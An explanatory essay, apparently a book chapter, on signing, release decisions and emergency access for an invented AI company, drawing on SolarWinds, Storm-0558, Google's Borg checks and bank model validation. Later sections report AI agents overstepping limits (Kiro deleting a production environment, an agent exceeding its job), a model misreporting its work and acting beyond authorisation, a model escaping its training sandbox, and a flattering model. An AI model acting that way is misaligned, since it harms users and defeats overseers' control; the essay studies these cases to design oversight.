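In-toto, an open framework for recording how software was made, extends signatures to every step of the process. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the required steps and whose keys may sign for each. Whoever performs a step then signs a record of the hashes of its input and output files. A program checks that the right keys signed and that each step started with the files that the previous step produced.

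Suppose the training service's record ends with weights of hash A, and the compression record lists A as input and B as output. If the evaluation report covers A but the bundle contains B, the program can report that nobody tested the compressed file. If the bundle contains a third hash, C, someone has introduced weights from elsewhere. The program can verify that the evaluator's key signed a record of the evaluation, but not whether the evaluation was any good.

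Recording a build this way no longer takes much work. Gupta's *Verified Builds* describes a GitHub tool that uses a few lines of configuration to produce a signed in-toto statement recording the repository, commit, workflow file and what triggered the build. Such a record could have exposed the Red Hat packages, but only if someone had compared it with the main branch.

A signature also stays valid after the file becomes unsuitable. An attacker who can't forge a signature may still be able to serve last year's bundle with its original signature. They could also combine the weights from one release with the filter threshold from another. Both files would have valid signatures, though nobody had tested them together.

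The Update Framework, a specification for securing software updates, calls these rollback and mix-and-match attacks. It counters them by splitting the signing between four roles, which The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains:

- Root names the keys that every other role may use, and how many of them must sign.
- Targets signs a list of the approved files' hashes.
- Snapshot signs a statement of which versions of those lists belong together.
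- Timestamp signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest.

The timestamp key has to stay online because a program uses it constantly. This makes it the easiest key to steal, but a thief gains little because the key can't approve a file. The root keys should stay offline, for instance on devices in a safe. The specification forbids online keys for any role that users ultimately rely on when they install a file.

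This rule conflicts with the automated signing service that SLSA describes, which must keep its key within reach of a program. The invented company can use both. The build service signs the provenance automatically, software checks it, and people with offline keys then sign the list of bundles allowed into production. This takes little work for new weights every few weeks, but taking keys out of a safe would soon become tedious for a prompt that changes three times a day. The Update Framework allows the targets role to delegate part of its authority, so the company could use an online key to approve prompts but not weights or filter settings, though someone who stole that key could still do a lot of damage with a prompt.

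### How many keys should it take?

All four roles can require signatures from several keys. The minimum number is the threshold. (This has nothing to do with the misuse filter's threshold.) Suppose that three people each hold one key, that a thief has a probability p = 0.01 of stealing any given key in a year, and that any two keys are enough to sign. The thief succeeds by stealing exactly two keys or all three:

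P(thief can sign) = 3p²(1−p) + p³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.0003

The company also has to be able to sign when it wants to. If each holder is unavailable 5% of the time, signing fails when at least two are unavailable. The same formula with 0.05 in place of 0.01 gives 0.00725, or about 0.7%. Other rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Thief can sign | Company cannot sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key, one holder | 1% | 5% |
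| Both of two keys | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three keys | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Any three of five keys | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Any one of three keys | 3% | 0.01% |

The two-of-three rule is both more secure and more convenient than a single key, which is unusual for a security measure. It makes theft about 34 times less likely to succeed and failure to sign about seven times less likely. Requiring both of two keys protects a little better against theft than the two-of-three rule, but it stops the company from signing almost one time in ten, and people who can't ship will look for a way around the rule. In the last row, the company solves the availability problem by letting any of three colleagues sign alone. It almost never has to wait for a signature, but the risk of theft is three times that of a single key.

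All these figures assume that thefts are independent, and that absences are too. Three keys in the same password manager give little more protection than one key. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attacker breaks into something all three holders share. The two-of-three risk then more than quadruples, from 0.0003 to about 0.0013, and most of it comes from the shared weakness. Absences can also coincide, for example in the last week of December.

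The Update Framework warns against counting two signatures from the same key, but that rule can't detect that Maya holds two different keys, just as a rule that counts approving accounts can't detect that one person controls two of them. A signature threshold also doesn't help if both key holders believe the same false report.

### Signing models in practice

Tools for signing AI models are recent. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), from Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer, say the software handles models of any format and size. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification followed in June.

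A large model usually consists of many files. The software hashes each file and records the hashes in a list called a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes. The signer then signs the manifest. A company could sign the weights but leave out the system prompt and filter settings, since most people wouldn't call those part of the model. The invented company should list all three in one manifest, so that changing a word of the prompt invalidates the signature on the release.

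The signer can use an ordinary key pair or Sigstore, a service that replaces the long-lived private key with a login. The person or program proves its identity to a provider such as Google or GitHub, receives a certificate for a key it uses only briefly, and signs. A public log called Rekor records the signature. This leaves no permanent key to steal, but the TanStack attackers got round this by stealing the login token.

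Anyone can obtain a valid Sigstore signature in their own name, so a verifier also needs to check who signed the model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives a command for this that takes the signer's expected identity and the provider that should have confirmed it. The invented company would enter its signing service's identity, and the check would reject a bundle that Maya had signed as herself.

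The public log also lets the company discover when a thief has signed something in its name, provided that it checks the log. SLSA recommends such logs for this reason. A company with unannounced models may not want to make its signing activity public, but if it keeps a private log instead, outsiders can't check it.

It is hard to tell how widely AI companies use any of this. OpenSSF (2025) thanks contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and others, but helping to write a specification doesn't show that a company signs the models it serves. Google (2025) planned to build signing into the sites where developers upload models and to extend it to datasets. Sigstore's package page, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still labelled the October 2025 release "alpha", meaning early software, and no newer release had appeared by May 2026.

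Even full adoption would leave gaps. Sharif, in a proposal submitted to the internet's main standards body, points out that Sigstore signs model files at rest but covers neither the origin of the training data nor the model's answers. Someone who gets a strange answer from the invented assistant can't tell from the answer which weights produced it.

### SolarWinds: a valid signature on a tampered build

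SolarWinds sells Orion, which companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. In 2020 it sent customers an update that contained a backdoor and carried the company's own signature.

The attackers had installed a program on a build server. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, the program checked every second whether the server had started building Orion. If so, it replaced one source file with a malicious version, waited for the build to finish and put the original back. Before replacing the file, it checked the original's hash, apparently because a mismatched file might have broken the build and made the developers suspicious. SolarWinds then signed the result and distributed it through its normal update process, as Krebs on Security (2021) recounts. Customers began receiving it in March 2020, and the security firm FireEye revealed the backdoor that December.

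Even a careful second reviewer would not have prevented this, because the malicious code was never in the version that reviewers read. A two-of-three signing rule wouldn't have either, since all three holders would have signed the same tampered build. The method CrowdStrike describes didn't require the attackers to have the signing key, because SolarWinds would sign the tampered build itself. The Hacker News (2021) reported that early evidence suggested the attackers had also compromised the code-signing infrastructure.

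If a second team had built Orion from the same source on its own machines, its file would not have contained the backdoor, and comparing the hashes would have revealed the difference. This works only if untampered builds of the same source produce identical files, which takes some engineering. Using a new, clean environment for every build, as SLSA level 3 requires, would also have hindered the attackers, whose program restarted with the server. It would not have been enough if they controlled the platform that creates those environments.

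The invented company can use a second builder to repeat packaging and compression, because these steps can be made to give the same output from the same input. Training is much harder to repeat. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences grow, so two untampered runs usually produce different weights. A second run may also cost as much as the first. For the weights, the company therefore relies much more on the isolation and records of the one service that trained them. It could at least have a different team rerun a short stretch of training from a saved checkpoint and confirm that the results are close.

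### Storm-0558: a stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that the group had a Microsoft signing key from 2016. The key signed login tokens, which show an email server that a user has already proved who they are, so the group could issue itself a token for almost any account.

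Someone who stole a model-signing key wouldn't need to get past the author, the reviewer or the tests, because everyone else relies on the signature as evidence that those steps took place.

Several of Microsoft's failures made the theft worse. The company had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced such keys by hand and stopped replacing them altogether that year after the process was linked to a major outage. It had no alarm for old keys still in use. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens let it open government departments' accounts.

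Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, including that an insider stole it while it was being created. In a September 2023 post, Microsoft said the group had probably got the key from a file saved when a system crashed. It later realised that it had no evidence of the key in any such file, but took six months to correct the post. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the theft had happened, so it is impossible to say whether better isolation of the key would have prevented it.

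Keeping the keys separate by purpose would have limited the damage. Microsoft had one set of keys for consumers and another for organisations, but its software didn't enforce the distinction. If it had, the State Department's email would have been safe from this key, though the 500 or so personal accounts would still have been exposed. A model company can get similar protection by using different keys for internal experiments and public releases, as long as its production servers reject the experimental key.

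The Board also recommends keeping a database of every token issued and accepting only tokens that appear in it. Storm-0558's tokens had valid signatures, but Microsoft had never issued them, so this check would have rejected them unless the group could also alter the database. For a model release, the equivalent is a list of everything the signing service has signed, kept by people who can't use the key. A thief would then have to compromise two systems under different control.

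Microsoft couldn't have required two of three human key holders to sign each login token, because people can't approve every login by hand. A company that releases new weights a few times a month can use this rule, and someone who stole one key couldn't sign anything. The company should still replace its keys often. Storm-0558 was using a seven-year-old key. The Board suggests replacing keys like Microsoft's automatically, for example every month. For offline keys that people hold, once or twice a year may be more realistic.

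## Deployers

Once the invented company's signing service has signed the bundle, somebody has to decide whether users should get it, and somebody has to start it on the servers. People call both "deployment". The release decision is a judgement about whether the model behaves well enough, for which users and with which safeguards. Technical deployment is an operation on files and machines, and it succeeds if the servers run exactly the bundle named in the release decision.

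The decision to release a model and the work of deploying it can fail separately. OpenAI's mistake with the flattering version of GPT-4o was deciding to launch it. The intended files reached the servers, so even a flawless deployment system would not have helped. In July 2025, an xAI code update brought obsolete instructions back into Grok's prompt. The company apparently never decided that users should get them, so a release committee could not have prevented the accident.

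Maya, who wrote the release, should not perform either act alone. She has worked on the weights for months and may have promised them by Friday, so she is badly placed to judge whether a tester's vague worry justifies a delay. If her account can also start programs in production, she can skip the decision.

### What the author and the deployer cannot do

Suppose an engineer called Ana runs the production servers. She can start a signed bundle but can't change it. Maya can change her own files but can't start them.

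| Restriction | Harm it prevents | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Maya cannot start a bundle | Weights that nobody reviewed reach users | A flaw that she hid in the reviewed weights |
| Ana cannot edit a bundle | Someone swaps the weights or threshold after approval | Ana starts an outdated bundle, or gives a new one to everybody at once |

The restriction on Maya keeps unapproved work out of production, but it doesn't stop bad work that reviewers approved. The restriction on Ana keeps her from altering approved work, which she is the last person to handle. She can still do damage by choosing a bad time or the wrong version, or by shutting the assistant down. If the company imposed only one of these restrictions, either Maya could start a file she wrote or Ana could write the file she starts.

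### How Google checks a program before it starts

Google runs hundreds of thousands of programs, which it calls jobs, on a system named Borg. *Binary Authorization for Borg*, which Google last updated in May 2024, describes the check Borg makes before starting a job. The check is meant to prevent any employee acting alone from affecting user data without authorisation, whether the employee is malicious, has lost control of an account or was given access by mistake.

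Each job runs under a service identity, which determines what data and which other services it can reach. Only the employees responsible for running a service can deploy jobs under its identity. The service's owners write a policy for that identity, and changing the policy is itself a code change that needs review. By default, the policy has three requirements:

- Google can trace the program back to source code that people can read, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
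- The build used code from a specified place in the main repository, which generally means that a second engineer reviewed it.
- Any settings supplied at the start went through the same review as code.

Starting a job then works like this:

1. An engineer or an automated service asks Borg to start a job, naming the packaged program and its settings.
2. Borg's central controller asks the authorisation system whether the job meets the policy for its identity.
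3. The authorisation system compares the program's signed provenance and its settings with the policy.
4. If they comply, the controller issues a certificate that lets the job prove its identity to other services, and Borg starts it.
5. If they don't, the controller issues no certificate and the job does not start, even if the person asking has permission to deploy.

Google (2019) lists the grounds for rejection as missing metadata, a departure from the official build process, and any other mismatch with the identity's policy.

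The requirement about settings matters because a deployer can change how a system behaves without changing the approved bundle. Suppose Ana starts the approved bundle but adds a command-line option that sets the misuse filter's threshold to 0.60. The bundle's hash is still correct and its signature is still valid, so checking only the bundle would let her lower the threshold without anyone else's approval. Google's default policy would stop the job because nobody had reviewed that setting.

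Google's description does not require different people to write a change and start the job that runs it. An engineer who helps run a service could write a change, get a colleague's approval and then start the job. The colleague provides the second-party check by reviewing the change, and the check when the job starts makes that review hard to avoid.

After a job starts, a separate process checks at least once a day whether it still complies with its policy, which may have changed since. If it doesn't, the system notifies the service's owners, who have to deal with the violation themselves. In rare cases, services can opt out of the check made when a job starts, with a justification, and engineers can override that check in an emergency.

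Two of Google's exceptions are important for AI. The strictest rules apply to services with access to user data or other sensitive information, while development jobs without such access may run with fewer controls. A job that trains a model on public text might have no access to user data, yet the model it produces could later serve millions of users. Google also says that human review before deployment does not suit the iterative development of machine-learning code, and that it uses other controls there, which it does not specify. The invented company should therefore base its policies on how a job's output could affect users, as well as on the data the job can read.

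Google says it was able to adopt these checks partly because most teams already used the same repository, build system and deployment method. An AI company may keep its code in a repository, its weights in a storage system and its filter settings in a web console. It would first have to bring these together, or the checks would cover only the code.

Google Cloud offers customers a related product, also called Binary Authorization, in which each stage of the pipeline signs its own attestation. If an attestation is missing, the software blocks the deployment. The invented company could treat the release decision as one more stage. The people who decide would sign a statement that names the bundle's hash and the permitted audience, and the servers would reject any bundle without a signed statement. Deploying the files would then depend on the judgement about the model, and neither Maya nor Ana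 could supply a missing statement.

### Staged rollout and rollback

An approved bundle may still have a fault that appears only in real use, so Ana releases it to a few users first. How much this helps depends on why the company is slow to react.

Suppose the assistant handles a million conversations a day, and a fault in the new release leads to one complaint per thousand conversations. The company notices the pattern after 100 complaints, or 100,000 conversations, and then needs two days to investigate and withdraw the release.

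| Share of conversations on the new release | Time until 100 complaints | Conversations affected before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4 hours | 2,100,000 |
| 1% | 10 days | 120,000 |

Staging doesn't reduce the first 100,000 conversations affected, because the company needs that many to notice the fault. It helps only during the two days of investigation, when the small rollout affects 20,000 more conversations and the full one affects two million. Staging also means that it takes much longer for anybody to learn of the problem.

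OpenAI rolled out its GPT-4o update quickly and finished before it found that the model was not behaving as it should. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and ended on Friday. OpenAI then monitored early usage for two days and identified the problem on Sunday. It had tested the model on a small number of users beforehand, but that test mostly measured whether they liked it, so a longer test of the same kind might have produced more favourable results.

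Someone other than Maya should decide when to widen each stage, using limits the company wrote down before the launch. Otherwise, it is tempting to explain away a bad number partway through a release.

To be able to roll back, the company needs to keep the previous bundle of weights, prompt and threshold ready to run. It should restore all three together, since nobody has tested old parts with new ones. A deployer should be able to do this alone and immediately, since reviewers have already approved the old bundle. But the servers should accept only the most recent approved bundle and the one before it, which limits what a malicious deployer can bring back.

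### The AWS outage involving Kiro

In December 2025 an outage hit Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon Web Services customers their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had been using Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* relays the central claim, from an anonymous source, that the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder, summarising the Financial Times report, put the outage at 13 hours.

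According to The Decoder, the agent had operator-level permissions, and nobody had to give a second approval. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which it called a user access control problem, not an AI autonomy problem. It added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action.

In a public reply, Amazon called the event a brief interruption caused by user error, a misconfigured role. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". TechTarget notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment.

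Amazon is right that the permissions were at fault, and a tired engineer with the same role could have typed the same command, but the agent also mattered. An engineer may hold excessive permissions for years without using them, because deleting a production system to fix a small problem would seem absurd. An agent with the same permissions can cause an outage if it treats deletion as a reasonable repair.

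Kiro's request for authorisation would not have added a second party either, because the agent asks the engineer who gave it the task, and the two count as one party. A check like Google's might not have helped, since it examines a job's contents before it starts, and deleting an environment does not start a job. The invented company therefore needs a separate rule that a second person must approve the deletion of a production system.

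After the reported deletion, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", among other safeguards. Amazon doesn't say whether a colleague approves the access or each command. Peer review would have stopped the deletion only if a colleague had to approve the command itself and read it before doing so.

A later dispute concerned Amazon's retail website. Fortune (2026) describes another Financial Times report, which said that an internal Amazon document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents until someone removed the phrase before a meeting. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for its engineers. Removing the agent's permissions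 would not have prevented the incident involving the wiki, because the engineer acted on the advice. A second person who knew the system might have recognised that the advice was out of date.

### How banks check their models

Banks have had to decide who may approve a model for much longer than AI companies have. They use statistical models to predict, for example, which borrowers will default. A modeller who has promised a profitable lending system has reasons to overlook its weaknesses, and so does the lending department that wants to use it.

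SR 11-7, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, became the standard American text on this problem. It calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. These people need incentives to find fault, the competence to do so, and enough influence to make others act on what they find.

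In general, the people who validate a model should not be responsible for developing or using it, and should have no stake in whether it is found valid. Developers may do some of the validation work, but an independent party must review that work critically and do further checks. Validators need explicit authority to challenge developers and to take their findings to more senior people. If a model's deficiencies are too severe to fix, the bank should reject it.

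The guidance treats independence as a means to an end, and tells banks to judge it by actions and outcomes, such as the problems that validators identified and what managers did about them. This is a better test than an organisation chart. If a validation department has approved 200 models in a row without requiring a change, the developers may be excellent, but it is more likely that the bank ignores its validators.

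In April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, attached to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge, which still requires expertise, sufficient independence and organisational standing. But it puts less weight on separate departments, because the quality of validation "depends on the rigor and effectiveness of the review" rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent business need prevents this, the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limits, and restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

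The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It covers a bank's credit-scoring formula but excludes generative AI and AI agents, such as a chatbot, as "novel and rapidly evolving", so each bank must choose suitable controls for them. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

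The agencies base their guidance on supervisory experience and industry feedback, which are useful evidence but weaker than a comparison between banks with independent validators and similar banks without them.

### Who decides at the AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons. In the versions they published in 2025, the steps before a release looked like this:

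| Company | Who assesses the evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders, which makes a recommendation | The company's leadership, with oversight by a committee of the board |
| Anthropic | Staff who report on the model's capabilities and safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write a safety case, an argument that the risk is acceptable | An internal governance body |

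The companies revise these frameworks often, so the details may have changed. In all three arrangements, the company that built the model also evaluated it and decided on its release. Outside testers could contribute findings but had no vote. Banks also usually employ their own validators. The main difference is that SR 11-7 asked for validators with no stake in the verdict, whereas the executives who decide on an AI release are also responsible for the company's revenue.

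Executives have a reasonable claim to the final decision, since they answer for the whole company and can weigh a delay against its costs. The invented company could leave the decision with its chief executive but require the evaluators to first send a written recommendation to both the chief executive and the board, so that the board will know if the chief executive overrules them.

These frameworks would probably not have caught the flattery in GPT-4o, because they concern catastrophic misuse and loss of control. A company also needs a release decision that covers ordinary behaviour.

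### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

The expert testers of OpenAI's April 2025 update had the competence that the banking test requires. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who knew its written rules for model behaviour thoroughly and spent significant time talking to each new model. It doesn't say whether any of them had worked on this update, so their independence is unclear.

The testers lacked influence over the launch. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on harm by malicious users. No deployment evaluation measured flattery, and nobody had asked the testers to look for it. Some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and good metrics, and it launched the model because the users who tried it had responded well.

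SR 11-7 had warned about this kind of evidence, because users of a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them and may think the risk is low simply because the results look favourable. The bank's users were lending managers, but someone whom a chat assistant has just complimented is in much the same position.

A company need not cancel a release whenever a tester feels uneasy, but it should at least stop the launch until somebody has worked out what is bothering the tester and tested for it. Suppose 5 in 100 updates have a serious flaw, and testers object to 80% of the flawed updates and 30% of the good ones. They will object to 4 flawed updates and 28 or 29 good ones, so only about 12% of their objections concern a real flaw, and cancelling every time would waste a lot of good work. But an update they object to is about eight times as likely to be flawed as one they don't.

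OpenAI promised to go somewhat further by explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch and treating issues such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking one. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add evaluations for flattery and, in some cases, an extra test phase with volunteers. OpenAI did not say who had made the decision to launch, or whether different people would make it in future.

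### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking back.

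Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting on its work. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it scored worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the reports do not name. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes one improvement, that the model was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. A model trained never to give up may well treat a missing permission as another obstacle, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and the risk of unauthorised action.

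This is good evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch at OpenAI, as the company had promised the year before, especially since the decision came one day before its annual developer conference. It is weaker evidence about who had authority over the launch, because the reports don't say who made the decision or whether executives could have overruled the safety team. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after its models broke into outside systems that summer, so executives had commercial and political reasons to be cautious.

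This decision also did not test the hardest of the 2025 promises, because Astra's evaluation results had got worse. With GPT-4o, the numbers looked good and only some people's impressions were bad. A better test would be a model that scores well and pleases its first users but still worries an experienced tester.

### When a model acts before anyone releases it

OpenAI stopped Astra from reaching the public, but it had already run Astra inside the company to get the test results. A company has to run any model to find out whether it is safe.

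On 20 September 2026, a different OpenAI model, still in training, escaped an environment meant to keep it offline. Mint reports that the model exploited a weakness involving DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place. No one had yet proposed releasing the model, so there had been no release decision.

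A delay of two and a half hours would matter more for an agent than for an ordinary program, because an agent that acts every five seconds can take 1,800 actions in that time. A daily check that notifies the owners, like the one Google runs on jobs already in service, would be far too slow. For a model with tools, the monitoring system should be able to stop the run by itself, and a person can decide afterwards whether to resume it.

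Internal use can also change without anyone noticing that a decision is needed. Anthropic's incident agent, for example, went beyond its job after the company upgraded the agent's model. If the company had treated the upgrade as a release to its own staff, someone would have had to ask how the new model behaved in that job.

Some of the 2025 frameworks did apply to models inside the company. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development for models at its highest level of danger, and Google DeepMind's framework extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Both rules depend on somebody recognising that a model has reached the threshold, which may happen only after staff have used it for a while.

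Stricter rules could stall research if every experiment needed approval, because researchers start many experiments a day. Even Google exempts iterative machine-learning work from its usual review. The invented company can avoid this delay by approving the training environment instead of each experiment. Two people check once that the environment has no route to the internet and no real credentials, and researchers may then run whatever they like inside it. Any change to the environment, or any move to a less restricted one, needs a new approval.

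| Where the new weights run | What they can reach | What someone other than Maya must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Training with tools | Practice files, no internet | The sealed environment |
| Safety evaluation | Copies of real systems | The test plan, and who can stop the test |
| Coding agent for staff | The company's own repository | An internal release of these exact weights |
| Public assistant | Users' conversations | The public release |

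Google's idea of attaching a policy to an identity suits this arrangement well. The weights file has the same hash in every row, but the servers would not run it as the staff's coding agent until somebody had signed the internal release.

Internal deployment needs more caution than its place before the public launch suggests. A public user can ask the assistant questions, while an employee's coding agent may be able to edit the filter, the evaluations or the deployment policy. Unless the company keeps those files out of the agent's reach, an agent running on Maya's new weights could help write the rules for the release of those weights.

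## Emergency access: how it is limited and audited

At 2:10 on a Saturday morning, the invented company's misuse filter starts blocking almost every question, including questions about how to respond to an overdose. Joel, the engineer on call, restores the previous bundle, which he may do alone. This doesn't help, because the fault is in the serving code that passes questions to the filter. He writes a one-line repair, but nobody is awake to review it, and the servers run only programs that the signing service has signed.

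Break-glass access would let Joel run the repair anyway, but it would set off an alarm and lead to a later review. *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (Brucker and Petritsch, 2009) describes it as a quick means of extending a person's access rights in exceptional cases. The name comes from fire alarms behind a glass cover, which anyone can break, though not without being noticed.

It is easy to confuse break-glass access with other arrangements that let people act quickly:

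| Arrangement | What it would let Joel do | How it differs from break-glass access |
|---|---|---|
| Standing administrator rights | Change the servers on any day, for any reason | He needs no emergency and sets off no alarm |
| Routine time-limited access | Work on the servers for an hour after a colleague agrees | It is part of the normal process and bypasses nothing |
| Approved exception | Run one service under looser rules | Somebody agreed to it beforehand, and it lasts until they withdraw it |
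| Shutdown control | Stop the assistant or its agents | It takes abilities away and gives him no new access |

Google's check on which programs may start treats emergencies differently from approved exceptions. A service with an approved exception has a looser policy, and its programs comply with that policy. An engineer who uses the emergency procedure starts a program that might not comply with its policy, so Google's daily check keeps looking for such programs afterwards. If a company turns a recurring emergency into a permanent exception, a check like this will no longer flag the programs involved.

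### Why build a way round the controls

Security systems rarely account for the risk of refusing access, as Povey (1999) points out in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*. In his example, someone with a deadline arrives early at work and finds that the printer's settings have changed. The administrator can't be found, and nobody else has permission to fix the settings.

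Zurko's *New Security Paradigms Workshop (NSPW '99)* recounts an example that Povey gave at the workshop. On a stormy night, the only bridge to a hospital is down. The night staff need information that they can't normally open, the system denies them access, and the patient dies. The people who wrote the hospital's access rules could hardly have foreseen the bridge closing. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, compare too little access to a denial-of-service attack on people trying to do their jobs.

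A company without an official emergency path will probably end up with an unofficial one. An engineer who has watched an outage continue because of a missing permission has a good reason to keep a copy of the administrator password and use it without telling anyone next time. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a book by Google engineers, describes two options for when the normal tools can't recover a system. The company can provide a break-glass function, or it can let people use powerful credentials directly, in a way that rules out reasonable auditing.

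The controls themselves can also cause an emergency. A bad update to the system that grants permissions may lock out everyone, including the people who could repair it. Google's deployment check has an emergency flag partly because a failure of the check could otherwise block every deployment.

Povey proposed a scheme broader than emergency access. He sorted actions into legitimate ones, which the rules allow; dangerous ones, which they forbid; and questionable ones, which may be fine but require more access than the person normally has. An ordinary system refuses questionable actions, while an "optimistic" system allows them, records them, and leaves an administrator to decide afterwards whether they were reasonable. To contain the damage, Povey required every permitted action to have a certified way of reversing its effects. The system must also record everything needed to reconstruct and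 reverse the action in a log that users can only add to. His prototype for the Solaris operating system recorded what programs did and could undo their changes to files.

The requirement that actions be reversible is the most useful part of this for an AI company. Joel can replace his repair with the old program in a minute, but nobody can take back a dangerous answer that a user has read, or weights that someone has copied to a private laptop. Povey thought his approach might suit time-critical work such as health care, but that in accounting the risk of fraud outweighed the benefits.

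Brucker and Petritsch are more cautious and give people extra permissions only at defined emergency levels. They compare policies by what they allow. Policy p refines policy q, written p ⊑ q, if q allows everything that p allows, so p is at least as strict. If the normal policy is r, the emergency policies are

L = {p : r ⊑ p and p ≠ r}

An emergency policy allows everything the normal policy does, and more. It applies only once someone activates it, and a separate policy sets who may do that. In the paper's example, only the owner of a medical record may normally change or delete it. At an emergency level, every user may read any record, for instance to check what medication an injured person takes, but still only the owner may alter it.

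The usual alternative is an emergency account with very broad powers, with its password kept in a sealed envelope or a safe. Such accounts take effort to maintain, and a thief who finds the password can do everything the account allows. With emergency levels, the invented company could let Joel run one unreviewed program in the filter service without also giving him access to the weights.

### When exceptions become routine

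Staff can come to use emergency access for routine work that the normal rules should have allowed. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed the logs of a Norwegian hospital's electronic patient records. The system relied heavily on exceptions to let staff open information they needed in unexpected situations. Staff used these exceptions so often and so widely that Rostad and Edsberg no longer considered them exceptions.

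This evidence is old, comes from one hospital, and concerns people reading records rather than changing software, so it can't be used to estimate how often an AI company's engineers would use emergency access. But the cause is probably general. If normal permissions don't fit the work, people will use the exception every day, and nobody will respond to an alarm that goes off that often. A snooping employee also becomes much harder to find among thousands of colleagues who use the same exception for good reasons.

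Auditing may not fix such a system. A Norwegian student thesis, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, simulated the problem in a fictional set-up and concluded that a large hospital could not feasibly check every log entry in which staff had extended their own access, and that checking even a few per cent would be a very large job. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it fits what Rostad and Edsberg found in real logs.

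Barrett and colleagues warn that audits can become a formality and break-glass use can become routine. They suggest that a team review the break-glass events from the last on-call shift at its weekly meeting. This puts some social pressure on engineers to use the normal tools, and it reveals what those tools lack. If Joel and his colleagues keep using break-glass access to restart the same program, the company should give the on-call engineer an ordinary, logged command for restarting it. Without such correction, the habit of bypassing controls can form within days, as it did at Bashi AI, where scripts suspended enforcement before each merge during a recorded emergency.

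Many emergencies call for a faster release with the same controls. Google used to install one standard set of files on all its data-centre machines and replace it every month. Urgent security patches didn't fit that schedule, so engineers added them as exceptions, and the list became increasingly complicated. *Design for Recovery* (Joyner, McCune and colleagues) describes how Google then separated the content of an update from the rate at which machines receive it. For an emergency release, engineers now raise some speed limits in the normal tools, which they know work because they use them all the time. In the invented company, a faster rollout would still install only signed files.

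### One emergency from start to finish

Nobody has reviewed Joel's repair, so even a faster version of the normal process would take too long. He asks for emergency access and has to state a reason. Google requires a justification from anyone who uses its emergency procedure, but a note like "filter broken" would not help a later reviewer much. Barrett and colleagues prefer a reference to a bug, ticket or customer case, because a program can check it. For example, when a support worker looks up someone's payment details, the program can confirm that the details belong to the customer who opened the case. Joel cites the incident ticket in his request, and software confirms that the ticket exists and concerns the filter.

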